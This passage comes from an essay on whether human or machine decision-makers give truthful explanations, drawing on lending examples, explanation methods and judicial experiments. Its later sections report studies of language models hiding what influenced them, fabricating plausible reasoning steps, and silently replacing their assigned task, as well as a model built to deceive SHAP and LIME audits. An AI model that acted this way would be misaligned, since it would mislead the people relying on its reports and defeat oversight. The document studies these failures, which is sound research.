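Some mistakes are discovered only when someone examines an individual case. Cox cites the case of Tammy Dobbs. An American program cut her medical assistance in half because its algorithm ignored one of her health conditions, and it took a lawsuit to uncover the error. Dobbs knew she had the condition, but she could not have known that the program ignored it unless someone told her which conditions counted.

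Huq would rely mainly on audits and better data, but allows that individual reviews might help reveal faults in the whole system. That concession matters more than Huq suggests, because a well-calibrated system needs a way to discover its errors, and the people it classifies hold information that no auditor has. They can supply it only if they learn what the system assumed about them. This supports giving everyone a list of the inputs used in their case and access to a human with the power to correct those inputs. It doesn't require that a human make the original decision or that people receive a full account of how the inputs produced the result.

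### Not knowing what "better" means

Cox's more general reply is that a right to a better decision is little comfort when nobody is sure what a better decision would be. The people who build machines face the same normative uncertainty that kept Judge Mann from stating his real reasons.

Cox separates normative uncertainty from two other problems. One is disagreement, since even a developer working alone can be unsure what a machine ought to do. The other is value alignment, computer scientists' term for getting a machine to do what its users want. Cox describes a children's programme in which two children tell their father, who is pretending to be a robot, to make sure they never have to tidy their playroom again. He reasons that the room would stay tidy without children, and puts them in the bin. The children knew what they wanted but gave a bad instruction, whereas under normative uncertainty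 the person giving the instruction doesn't know what to want.

This happens quickly in lending decisions. Suppose a bank's model marks some borrowers as bad risks, and the bank checks the model's performance on two groups of 100 past borrowers.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who defaulted | 50 | 20 |
| Borrowers marked as bad risks | 50 | 20 |
| Marked borrowers who defaulted | 40 of 50 (80 percent) | 16 of 20 (80 percent) |
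| Repaying borrowers marked by mistake | 10 of 50 (20 percent) | 4 of 80 (5 percent) |

A mark is right 80 percent of the time in both groups, but people in Group 1 who repay are four times as likely to be marked by mistake. The model therefore treats the groups equally by one measure but not by the other. As Huq acknowledges, when groups differ in this way, no system can generally equalise all the common measures of error at once. The same limit applies to human loan officers. A bank that wants its model to be well calibrated has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and it can't get the answer from the data or the model.

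The usual response is to pick the most plausible answer and build it in. Cox argues that this is irrational, because it ignores how serious the mistake would be if that answer were wrong. Suppose the developers of a machine judge are 90 percent confident in a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake, and 10 percent confident in another on which ruling for the defendant would be a terrible one. If the minor mistake scores 1 and the terrible one 100 (illustrative scores, not Cox's), the expected severity is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for ruling for the plaintiff and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for ruling for the defendant. Yet a machine that follows only the favoured theory will rule for the defendant every time.

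But the developers could program the machine to do this calculation. The lack of a common scale between theories would hinder the machine, as it does human judges. Cox suggests that people expect a wise judge to consider such doubts but offers no evidence of how often actual judges do. The reply therefore weakens the claim that machines decide better without showing that humans decide better.

Some comparisons don't require a complete theory of what is better. If a bail model leads to fewer missed court dates and no more people in jail, someone who cares only about those two outcomes can call it an improvement without knowing how to weigh one against the other. Uncertainty about how to weigh outcomes matters when a gain in one respect brings a loss in another, as when an accurate but opaque machine replaces a less accurate human who explains decisions. Supporters of the better decision argument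 and defenders of the argument from explanation both need to say how much accuracy an explanation is worth.

### How much to decide in advance

Cox would replace the question of whether humans or machines decide better with one about "scope of choice", meaning how much to settle at once. A diner, for example, can order each dish separately or commit to a set menu. A person can likewise decide case by case or settle many cases in advance, but a conventional machine requires the second approach because its developers fix its rules or its goal before it handles any cases.

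Deciding in advance is sometimes wise. Cox's example is the rule that drivers should not swerve for squirrels, since a driver who swerves is likely to end up in a ditch and hit the squirrel anyway. A driver who waits to decide until the squirrel appears will swerve by instinct. The rule fails for kangaroos, which are dangerous to hit, and a machine trained only on squirrels may not cope with one. It could still drive better than a human where squirrels are common and kangaroos are rare, which illustrates Huq's point about accepting some errors to have fewer overall.

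Courts have more reason to wait. A new case may contain a fact that nobody had thought about, and it may show that a principle that seemed right has unacceptable results. A judge can reconsider the principle while deciding the case, but a conventional machine keeps applying it until someone changes the program. Cox uses this to revive the complaint that machines don't treat people as individuals. The worry is that an unusual person's case might have changed a thoughtful decider's mind about the right rule. This matters little for the bank, which handles thousands of similar applications and can revise its policy every few months, but a great deal for someone whose liberty depends on a question that no court has considered.

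Even this does not permanently favour humans. Cox describes research on "assistance games", in which a machine starts unsure what a person wants and can act cautiously or ask questions. Such a machine doesn't need a complete goal in advance and might suit even a court, provided that it keeps consulting people. A language model can also consider an unfamiliar fact without a rule written for it, although its training has already shaped how it will respond. If it stops to ask a judge which principle should govern a new kind of case, a human takes part at the point where, according to Huq, people have no general right to one. The judge could explain the choice of principle to the parties but might be unable to explain how the machine applied it.

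## Tests of the explanations machines give

Premise 2 of the argument from explanation is that the machines able to make certain decisions cannot give aligned explanations of those decisions. Researchers test this by comparing the reasons given for a machine's output with what actually produced it. A scoring model needs a separate method to supply the reasons, while a language model writes its own.

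The comparison is easiest when the tester already knows the answer, so suppose that the bank's model is small enough to read. It starts everyone at a 3 percent risk of default and adds 3 percentage points for an income under $40,000. It adds another 6 points for anyone who has changed address at least three times in two years and applies between one and five in the morning. Neither the moves nor the hour adds anything alone. The applicant earns $34,000, has moved three times in the past two years and applied at 4:30 in the morning. Her estimated risk is 3 + 3 + 6 = 12 percent, and the bank refuses her.

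### Shapley values

Feature attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs. Many use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to split a team's winnings fairly among its members. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in a method called SHAP.

The calculation compares the applicant with a reference applicant, here someone who earns $50,000, has not moved and applies at noon. The model puts that person's risk at 3 percent, which leaves 9 points to explain. The reference applicant's entries are then replaced with the actual applicant's one by one, and each replacement raises the risk by some amount. Those amounts depend on the order of replacement, so each entry's rise is averaged over all six possible orders.

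| Order of replacement | Points from income | Points from addresses | Points from hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, addresses, hour | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Income, hour, addresses | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Addresses, income, hour | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Addresses, hour, income | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Hour, income, addresses | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Hour, addresses, income | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In general, the Shapley value of input i is

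φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output for someone with the applicant's entries for S and the reference applicant's entries for everything else. Her addresses raise the risk only when S contains the hour, so their value is ⅙ × 6 + ⅓ × 6 = 3.

The three values are equal, although the model treats the inputs very differently. A model that added 3 points for each of the three facts would have the same Shapley values. Waiting until breakfast would lower her risk to 9 percent under that model, but to 6 percent under the bank's. Nobody could tell from the values that her moves counted against her only because of the hour, which is probably the part of the rule she would most want to dispute.

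The bank can also choose whom to compare her with. If the reference applicant also applied at half past four, her addresses get 6 points, her income 3 and the hour nothing. If the reference applicant also moved three times but applied at noon, the hour gets 6 points and her addresses nothing. Both sets of values are arithmetically correct. The software usually averages over a sample of past applicants, but someone still chooses the sample. The software also has to estimate the values, because an exact calculation with twenty inputs would involve more than a million combinations of entries.

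### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised the idea in a 2018 article. If x is the applicant's file and f(x) her estimated risk, the software looks for another file, x′, that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 10 percent,

where d measures how different two files are. One common way to measure this is to divide each change by the amount that the entry typically varies among past applicants. Suppose those amounts are $12,000 of income, one move and four hours.

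| Change to her file | New risk | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 more income | 9 percent | 0.5 |
| One move fewer | 6 percent | 1 |
| Form sent half an hour later, at five | 6 percent | 0.125 |

Any of these changes would have got her the loan. The change of hour is the smallest by this measure, but the bank could choose another measure or set the software to vary only financial entries. It would then write to her that she would have qualified with an income of $40,000.

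That statement is true of the model that refused her. If people were owed only a statement like this, premise 2 would be false even for a model nobody can interpret. But the letter leaves out the two facts that together added twice as many points as her income. A lender that wants to hide those facts can truthfully cite the more respectable counterfactual instead.

Legal scholars disagree about how much this matters. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, suggests that counterfactuals might be useful in credit scoring, in line with a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that counterfactuals fail to connect statistical inference with normative legitimacy. The loan case partly supports both views. If the bank tells the applicant that the hour of her application counted against her, she can get the loan by reapplying after breakfast,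 but she still has no reason to think the bank was entitled to consider the hour.

### Disagreement, manipulation and faithfulness

Real models have no short, known rule to check an explanation against, so one indirect test is whether different explanation methods agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP. The methods often differed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input had counted for or against a person. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements in their own work.

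Two methods of explaining a decision can disagree without either being wrong, as the choice of reference applicant shows. This is a problem because the bank picks the method. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that this freedom to choose makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable when the giver and the recipient have opposed interests, as a lender and a refused applicant do.

A dishonest lender can go further and build a model that misleads the explanation methods, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues, showed. To explain a decision, LIME and SHAP feed the model many invented applicants, some with combinations of entries that no real person would have. The researchers trained their model to tell invented applicants from real ones, then apply a discriminatory rule to the real applicants and a harmless rule to the invented ones. In a test on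 German credit data, the model judged real applicants by gender, while the explanations mostly pointed to something innocuous.

A clean explanation therefore doesn't prove that a lender is honest. Explanations of honest lenders' models may still usually be accurate, and an auditor with access to the code could look for a gatekeeper.

Some methods fail without anyone trying to fool them. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image-recognition networks with random numbers. Several methods for highlighting the important parts of a picture still highlighted nearly the same parts, so their results could not have depended much on what the network had learned. In *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024), Clark, Zhumagambetov and colleagues concluded that popular methods cannot reliably answer important questions about a model, its training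 data or a particular input.

Researchers now commonly test faithfulness by hiding the inputs that an explanation marks as important and checking how the output changes. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses two such measures. An explanation has high sufficiency if its top-ranked inputs alone reproduce the prediction, and high comprehensiveness if it gives a high rank to all the inputs that matter. In the loan case, an explanation that omitted the hour would score low on comprehensiveness, because changing the hour to noon halves the applicant's risk.

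The tests themselves are unsettled. Different criteria for faithfulness can give conflicting results, a problem that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses. *Position* (2026), which calls for more work on the field's foundations, used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77 percent proposed a new method, while only 11 percent formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve.

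There may also be a limit that better methods can't remove. *The Explainability Trilemma* describes a theorem by a researcher named Rao that no set of rules can simultaneously allow models of unlimited capability, require explanations simple enough for ordinary people, and ensure that the explanations match the models closely. The theorem is related to Babic and Cohen's argument that a second model built to approximate the first doesn't supply the first model's reasons. As *The Explainability Trilemma* points out, the theorem doesn't establish how often the explanation and the model diverge or whether the differences matter in a given use. A simple explanation that is wrong about one applicant in 10,000 would be a minor drawback if it allowed the use of a better model, but one that is wrong about every third applicant would be useless.

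All these results concern opaque models that need a second method to explain them. The results give premise 2 considerable support for those models, but they don't apply to a lender that can send applicants its actual rule.

### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Even if the bank is honest and its explanation is accurate, the applicant might still want to show that the bank should have lent to her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by three researchers in Germany, proves that popular explanation methods give her much weaker grounds for this than legal scholars have assumed.

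The proof depends on two senses in which a refusal can be wrong. A refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid the loan. It is epistemically incorrect if people with her true entries default no more than 10 percent of the time, because the bank's policy is to approve such applicants. The bank doesn't know whether either condition holds and has only its model's estimate, based on the entries it holds.

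Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find errors by comparing an explanation with their own intuitions. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances, and she rightly thinks this is absurd. Then the model is inaccurate for someone whose file is close to hers, but it may still be right about her. Since nearly every model makes errors somewhere, the bank has little reason to reverse its decision.

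Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness. An applicant learns that someone almost identical to her would have got the loan, and she objects that similar people deserve the same answer. But similar people sometimes deserve different answers, as when one is 17 and the other is 18 and legally able to borrow. Even when they deserve the same answer, the mistake may be approving the other person, not rejecting her. The paper proves a similar result for Anchors, a method that looks for a few entries in an application that almost always settle the decision for people like the applicant.

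The paper then identifies three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal:

- **Conflicting models.** Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting weights, so the same data can yield many equally accurate models. Suppose the bank trains 100 of them, and 30 would approve her while 70 would refuse. If her entries are correct, the estimated chance that a model chosen in this way decides her case wrongly is at least 30 percent, the smaller of the two shares.
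- **Wrong entries.** If she can prove that the bank has her income wrong, and the model approves her with the right figure, the bank can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. To find this out, she needs a list of her entries and the ability to run the model with different ones.
- **Overruling evidence.** A fact that the model doesn't consider may settle the matter. A student whom software accuses of cheating could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts.

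None of these requires an account of how the model works. Explanations of a transparent model have the same limit. If the bank published its three-line rule, the applicant would know exactly why it refused her, but she would still need data on how people like her repay to show that the refusal was wrong. Because post-hoc explanations are unreliable, Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, would allow full automation only with interpretable models, so that people can identify and overturn unfair decisions. The bank example complicates that conclusion, because a readable model makes some kinds of unfairness visible, such as points deducted for gender, but can't reveal a mistaken prediction.

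Only overruling evidence gives some support to human involvement, because a professor can look at whatever the student brings, whereas a scoring model accepts a fixed list of inputs. But a language model can also read a student's drafts.

Another criticism is that the explanations are no use to the people who get them. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, calls them a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender formally complies with transparency rules and the consumer learns nothing she can act on. Developers designed most of these methods for their own use, to find bugs and improve models. Researchers showed lawyers passages of text in which LIME, SHAP and a third method had marked the influential parts, and the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them. Figures for a model as a whole can also mislead in a particular case. Income might have half of the total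 weight across all applicants, even though one person was refused because of her credit history.

Górski thinks the consumer should get a justification instead, one that sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and argues from them to the result. Judges aren't expected to describe the brain activity behind their rulings. But a judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert has decided, and Górski would hold a bank that relies on a scoring system to the same standard.

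This harsh assessment of machine explanations does little to support the argument from explanation, because a bank can justify a refusal even if its model is opaque. But Górski also wants consumers to receive knowledge they can act on, and the bank can provide that only if it learns something true about how its model behaves.

According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber finds that the literature meant to connect law with explanation methods mostly fails to do so. This may be partly because there is no single legal standard. An earlier study of European and German law by Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) found that different legal grounds, such as data protection and product liability, require explanations with different properties.

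### True reasons that don't help

Agencies and companies increasingly use language models to turn decisions into readable letters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar 2026) tested how well 20 models explain refusals under fixed rules. Three of the seven rule systems came from American food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four control access to computer systems. The models received the policy, the request and the decision, which was all they needed to give the correct reasons.

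In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact disqualifies a family. In its explanation, Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, correctly identified the excess assets and cited the right regulation, but did not mention the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

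Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. A recourse-valid explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every independent ground for refusal. The family's two grounds have no fact in common, so an explanation that gives only one of them can't be recourse-valid. In six of the seven rule systems, the same was true of at least 95 percent of refusals with several grounds.

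Common ways of grading explanations miss cases where a person could act on the explanation and still be refused. This was true of 37 percent of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true ground for refusal. Other language models, when asked whether the stated reasons were correct, approved nearly every explanation. A strong model caught the failures when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work.

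The best models did much better. Five from Anthropic and OpenAI gave valid recourse in 92 to 99 percent of the cases with several reasons. Four open models scored between 40 and 77 percent, which rose to between 89 and 99 percent when they could reason at length before answering. But when a refusal had four or more independent grounds, six of the nine strongest set-ups fell below 80 percent. Asking for every applicable rule helped all the open models that had room to improve. These scores are somewhat generous, because an explanation passes if some change to the cited facts would work, even if a reader wouldn't know which change to make.

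The models could read the rules, so opacity didn't cause their failures. A clerk who gives the first sufficient reason and stops would make the same mistake. So for decisions made under written rules, the study mostly counts against premise 2, at least for the strongest models. It doesn't test whether a language model can explain its own decisions.

### Planted hints and unmentioned biases

To test that, researchers add something to the model's input that should not affect its decision. Suppose a bank has a language model read loan files, write out its reasoning and then decide. The testers run the same file twice, the second time with a note saying that the branch manager would reject the application. If the model approves the first version and refuses the second, the note changed the decision. The testers then check whether the reasoning mentions the note or only the applicant's debts.

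Miles Turpin and colleagues did the first well-known experiment of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put worked examples before each multiple-choice question, arranged so that the right answer in the examples was always "A". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose "A" more often, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent over 13 kinds of task. In their written reasoning, the models almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

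Later models write much longer reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

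These figures are better than those from 2023, when models rarely disclosed what had influenced their answers, but they are still poor for anyone who relies on the stated reasons. They are also more than a year old. A single percentage can mislead because a model's faithfulness varies with where and how testers deliver a cue, as *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds. For the newest models, outsiders have only scattered evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety reports. Outsiders can run their own tests, as Mayne and colleagues did on 18 frontier models.

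Critics of the hint experiments point out that an account can leave something out without being false. The title of one recent paper says that a chain of thought "can be faithful without hint verbalization". A model might weigh the applicant's debts just as its reasoning describes and also give some weight to the manager's note. Its account would then be true but incomplete, like the opinion in which Judge Mann gives a legal reason he half believes and leaves out the coin toss. The omission is serious for the applicant because, if the note changed the decision, she would have got the loan without it, and the letter would give her no reason to suspect that the note existed.

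A related test checks whether the written reasoning contributes to the answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others, so the models relied on the written reasoning for some tasks but made little use of it for others.

Real files contain facts that ought not to matter. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used software to search for such facts in loan, hiring and university admissions decisions. The software proposes facts that might influence a model, alters them in the files, and keeps those that shift the decisions without appearing in the model's stated reasons. Five of seven models favoured female candidates in hiring. Some models also favoured applicants proficient in English. Decisions typically shifted by 3 to 5 percent, less than the 6 to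 12 percent in an earlier study, which had found that written reasoning reduces bias.

A shift of this size would leave most applicants' results unchanged, and a bank could read thousands of its model's explanations without noticing it. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed demographic factors the most, often mentioning them in its reasoning when other models did not. The study therefore supports premise 2 where it matters most for discrimination, since the omitted reasons were the illicit ones. It also shows that the researchers could discover the operative reasons by comparing many altered files, without relying on the models' explanations.

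A model's stated reasoning can also describe a different task from the one it was given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that depart from their instructions without saying so. In many of Claude Sonnet's failures, the reasoning looked responsible, but the model had replaced the task with a safety evaluation. Only someone who had the original instruction could detect the switch. When a model reasoned explicitly about staying faithful to the task, it almost always stayed faithful. The same problem could arise when an official tells a model to apply an agency's eligibility rules, and a claimant who saw only the explanation could not discover it.

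### Stated methods and internal computation

All these experiments infer a model's operative reasons from its behaviour, whereas interpretability researchers look for them in the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the size of the sum, another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

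The model added the numbers correctly and gave an explanation that would satisfy any teacher, but the explanation did not describe how it had computed the answer. It had presumably learned to describe addition from written explanations and to perform it in some other way. A second case more closely resembles a judge who decides first and reasons afterwards. The researchers gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it and suggested an answer. The model worked backwards from the suggested answer to find an intermediate figure that would produce it, then presented that figure as a step in a genuine calculation.

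These cases support premise 2 as a claim about what models write about themselves, but they weaken it as a claim about what anyone can find out, because the researchers did recover the process the model used. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were far shorter than a loan file or a legal brief. The method also relies on a simplified replacement for parts of the network, so Babic and Cohen's complaint about stand-ins applies to it. The researchers partly answered this complaint by altering the original network and checking that its output changed as their account predicted. Later work tries to connect a model's written reasoning directly to its computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), for example, aims to detect unfaithful reasoning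 by putting that computation into words.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues looked for signs that models can report their own workings accurately. They trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and a second model to predict the first model's answers, using the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it used information about itself that its past answers did not contain. The advantage disappeared on more complicated tasks.

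*Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, comes closest to the bank's problem. The researchers trained GPT-4o to choose between pairs of options, including flats, holidays and loans, according to randomly generated weights. In one kind of choice, natural light might count heavily and quiet surroundings very little. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute, its answers tracked the hidden weights, though imperfectly. Further training on accurate reports improved its answers, even for kinds of choice that this training had not covered.

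This is direct evidence against the strong form of premise 2, on which a complex network can't give its operative reasons. The weights were random, so the model couldn't have learned a plausible account of them from other texts. But the researchers had installed simple weights and knew the right answers. A model that refuses a loan after reading a full file may not be using anything as simple as a set of weights, and a report that is accurate on average can still be wrong about one applicant. Another experiment suggests how unreliable self-reports can be. In 2025 Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude models as they ran and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, correctly detected and named the concept only about 20 percent of the time.

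A bank that used a language model could therefore test the model's stated reasons before sending the letter. If the stated reason is low income, the bank can raise the income in the file, rerun the application several times and see whether the refusals stop. This would catch many false reasons with little effort. Omitted reasons are harder to find, because the bank has to guess which other facts to vary, and a lender that benefits from an unmentioned bias has little incentive to look for it.

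## Experiments on how people explain their own decisions

Psychologists tested people with planted hints long before anyone tested language models that way. They changed something that ought not to matter, checked whether people decided differently, and asked them for their reasons. The results bear on premise 3 of the argument from explanation, the claim that humans can give aligned explanations. Unlike Cox's conscientious judge, who knows what settled the case and leaves it out of the opinion, the people in these experiments were willing to give their real reasons but often didn't know them.

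### Influences that people don't notice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

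In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer Tide when the researchers asked them to name a detergent. Across all the questions, the word pairs doubled the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. The students said they named Tide because it was the best-known brand, or because their mothers used it.

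A third experiment, which Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, resembled a hiring decision. Students read about a woman who had applied to work at a crisis centre. The researchers varied several facts about her, such as whether she was attractive, had good grades or had spilled coffee at her interview. The students rated her character and estimated how much each fact had influenced them. Their estimates had almost nothing to do with the facts' actual influence, except when they were rating her intelligence. The estimates closely matched the guesses of people who had never read her file. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a decision by applying a common theory of what influences such decisions, which an outsider could apply just as well. A loan officer who explained a refusal this way would cite low income because everyone knows that lenders care about income.

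Critics thought the tests were unfair. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the effect of position appears only when many shoppers are compared, which no shopper could do. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may have worked indirectly. If shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the latest pair, someone who said that the last pair felt best might have been reporting the immediate cause correctly. More encouragingly, Adam Morris and colleagues found in 2025 that people choosing between options with several attributes could report fairly accurately how much weight they had given each one. GPT-4o did something similar in the *Self-Interpretability* experiments.

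People seem to know a fair amount about how they weigh the considerations they have in mind, and much less about influences they don't think of as considerations. A loan officer might correctly report that she cares more about debts than about income, without knowing that a smart suit improves an applicant's chances. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know about influences like the suit, which the officer's explanation would leave out.

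### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it.

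People noticed the switch at the time in no more than 13 percent of these trials. The figure rose to only about a quarter when the researchers counted everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. The rest defended a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had actually picked wore none. The researchers found that explanations of the switched choices were about as specific, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones.

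So a listener can't tell from how such an explanation sounds whether it is true. But people may explain their choices better with help. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the trick and had a trained interviewer guide some participants through a detailed description of how they had made their choice. Those participants detected 80 percent of the switches. A good interviewer might draw a better explanation out of a loan officer than the refusal letter contains, although few lenders would pay for the interview.

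### Thirty-two federal judges

Choosing between faces is a matter of taste and has no consequences. One might expect judges to explain their decisions more accurately, because they choose between legal arguments and write reasons for a living. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges an appeal to decide and compared the factors that influenced their rulings with the reasons they wrote. The study's *Online Appendix* (2026) reproduces the briefs and each judge's reasons.

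The judges were asked to imagine sitting on the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They had 50 minutes to read the materials, reach a decision and sketch their reasons. The defendant had been the most senior officer in a neighbouring country's army. He had arranged ammunition, fuel and officers' salaries for an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was attacking civilians, and a lower court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. Both sides accepted these facts and disagreed only about whether the law required him to have "specifically directed" his help at the crimes. If the law did require this, he had to go free.

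Spamann and Klöhn varied two things at random, one of which was the defendant. Some judges got a case against a Serb general who had mocked the tribunal and said he regretted only that the war had not killed more of Serbia's enemies. Others got a case against a Croat general who expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Neither man's attitude affects what counts as aiding and abetting.

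The experiment varied the defendant and the precedent, an earlier ruling by the same appeals chamber. One ruling rejected the requirement of specific direction, which helped the prosecution. The other included specific direction in a definition of aiding and abetting, which helped the accused general. Neither ruling was a strong precedent. The first concerned a commander who had assisted his own army, and the second had defined aiding and abetting only to contrast it with something else. Law professors who read a description of the experiment predicted that the precedent would have a stronger effect than the defendant.

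| What the judge received | Judges who upheld the conviction |
|---|---|
| Unsympathetic defendant | 13 of 15 (87 percent) |
| Sympathetic defendant | 7 of 17 (41 percent) |
| Precedent that helped the prosecution | 11 of 18 (61 percent) |
| Precedent that helped the defendant | 9 of 14 (64 percent) |

The professors were wrong, since the defendant made a difference of about 45 percentage points and the precedent had no detectable effect. Anyone who read only the judges' reasons would have agreed with the professors. Twenty judges discussed the precedent, and others wrote about the statute or the general's knowledge of the crimes. According to Spamann and Klöhn, no judge mentioned the defendant's characteristics. One judge, who upheld the Croat general's conviction, did refer to "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over", but only to dismiss it.

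Among the judges assigned the Serb general's case, all five who discussed the ruling that helped the prosecution followed it, while five of the six who discussed the ruling that helped the defence did not. Some of those five dismissed the defence ruling's definition as dicta. Another judge admitted that the statement in the prosecution's ruling was also dicta but thought it "should be transformed into decisional law". Each argument is respectable, and these judges may simply have thought that the conviction was correct. But if a judge cites a precedent when it supports the result and sets it aside when it doesn't, the precedent did not produce the result.

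Taken at face value, the 45-point gap means that at least nearly half of the judges would have ruled differently on the other general, though nobody can say which ones. They need not have been lying about their reasons, since dislike of the Serb general could have made the prosecution's legal argument seem stronger. Unlike Judge Mann, who knew about his coin, a judge in that position would sincerely cite the argument without knowing what had decided the ruling.

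The experiment was small, and the judges were working quickly in an unfamiliar area of law. One wrote that the outcome "could have been completely different" with the usual amount of time. Three judges also seem to have entered the wrong ruling, because their reasons support the opposite one. Correcting those three rulings would narrow the gap between the defendants to about 40 points.

### The same case in seven countries

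The sympathy effect looks much smaller in a larger sample. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, reported results from 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction only nine percentage points more often than the sympathetic defendant's. If the defendant made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time. Since the sample includes American judges from the first study, the gap elsewhere must have been smaller still.

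The precedent had little effect in this sample either. It changed the rate by five or six points, even though one of the three versions was a disguised copy of the tribunal's actual ruling on the same facts. Even among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the difference was only about ten points. After ruling, the judges set a prison sentence, and the instructions included an example of 10, 25 or 40 years. Judges who saw a longer example tended to give longer sentences.

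Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had 61 federal judges decide a different case, a dispute over a car accident. They found no sympathy effect and at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions. The 45-point gap was therefore probably an overestimate. The evidence that judges cite precedents that barely affect them is stronger, but it concerns disputed questions where precedents are weak or point in different directions. Spamann and colleagues note that American courts did follow the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage.

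*Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) reported that precedent influenced the Chinese judges. Of those who received the precedent that strongly favoured the general, 60 percent reversed his conviction, compared with 14 and 18 percent of those who received the other two. Yet only 29 percent mentioned any precedent in their reasons. China's highest court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis of a judgment, except for a small set it has selected, and most Chinese judges say in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal role.

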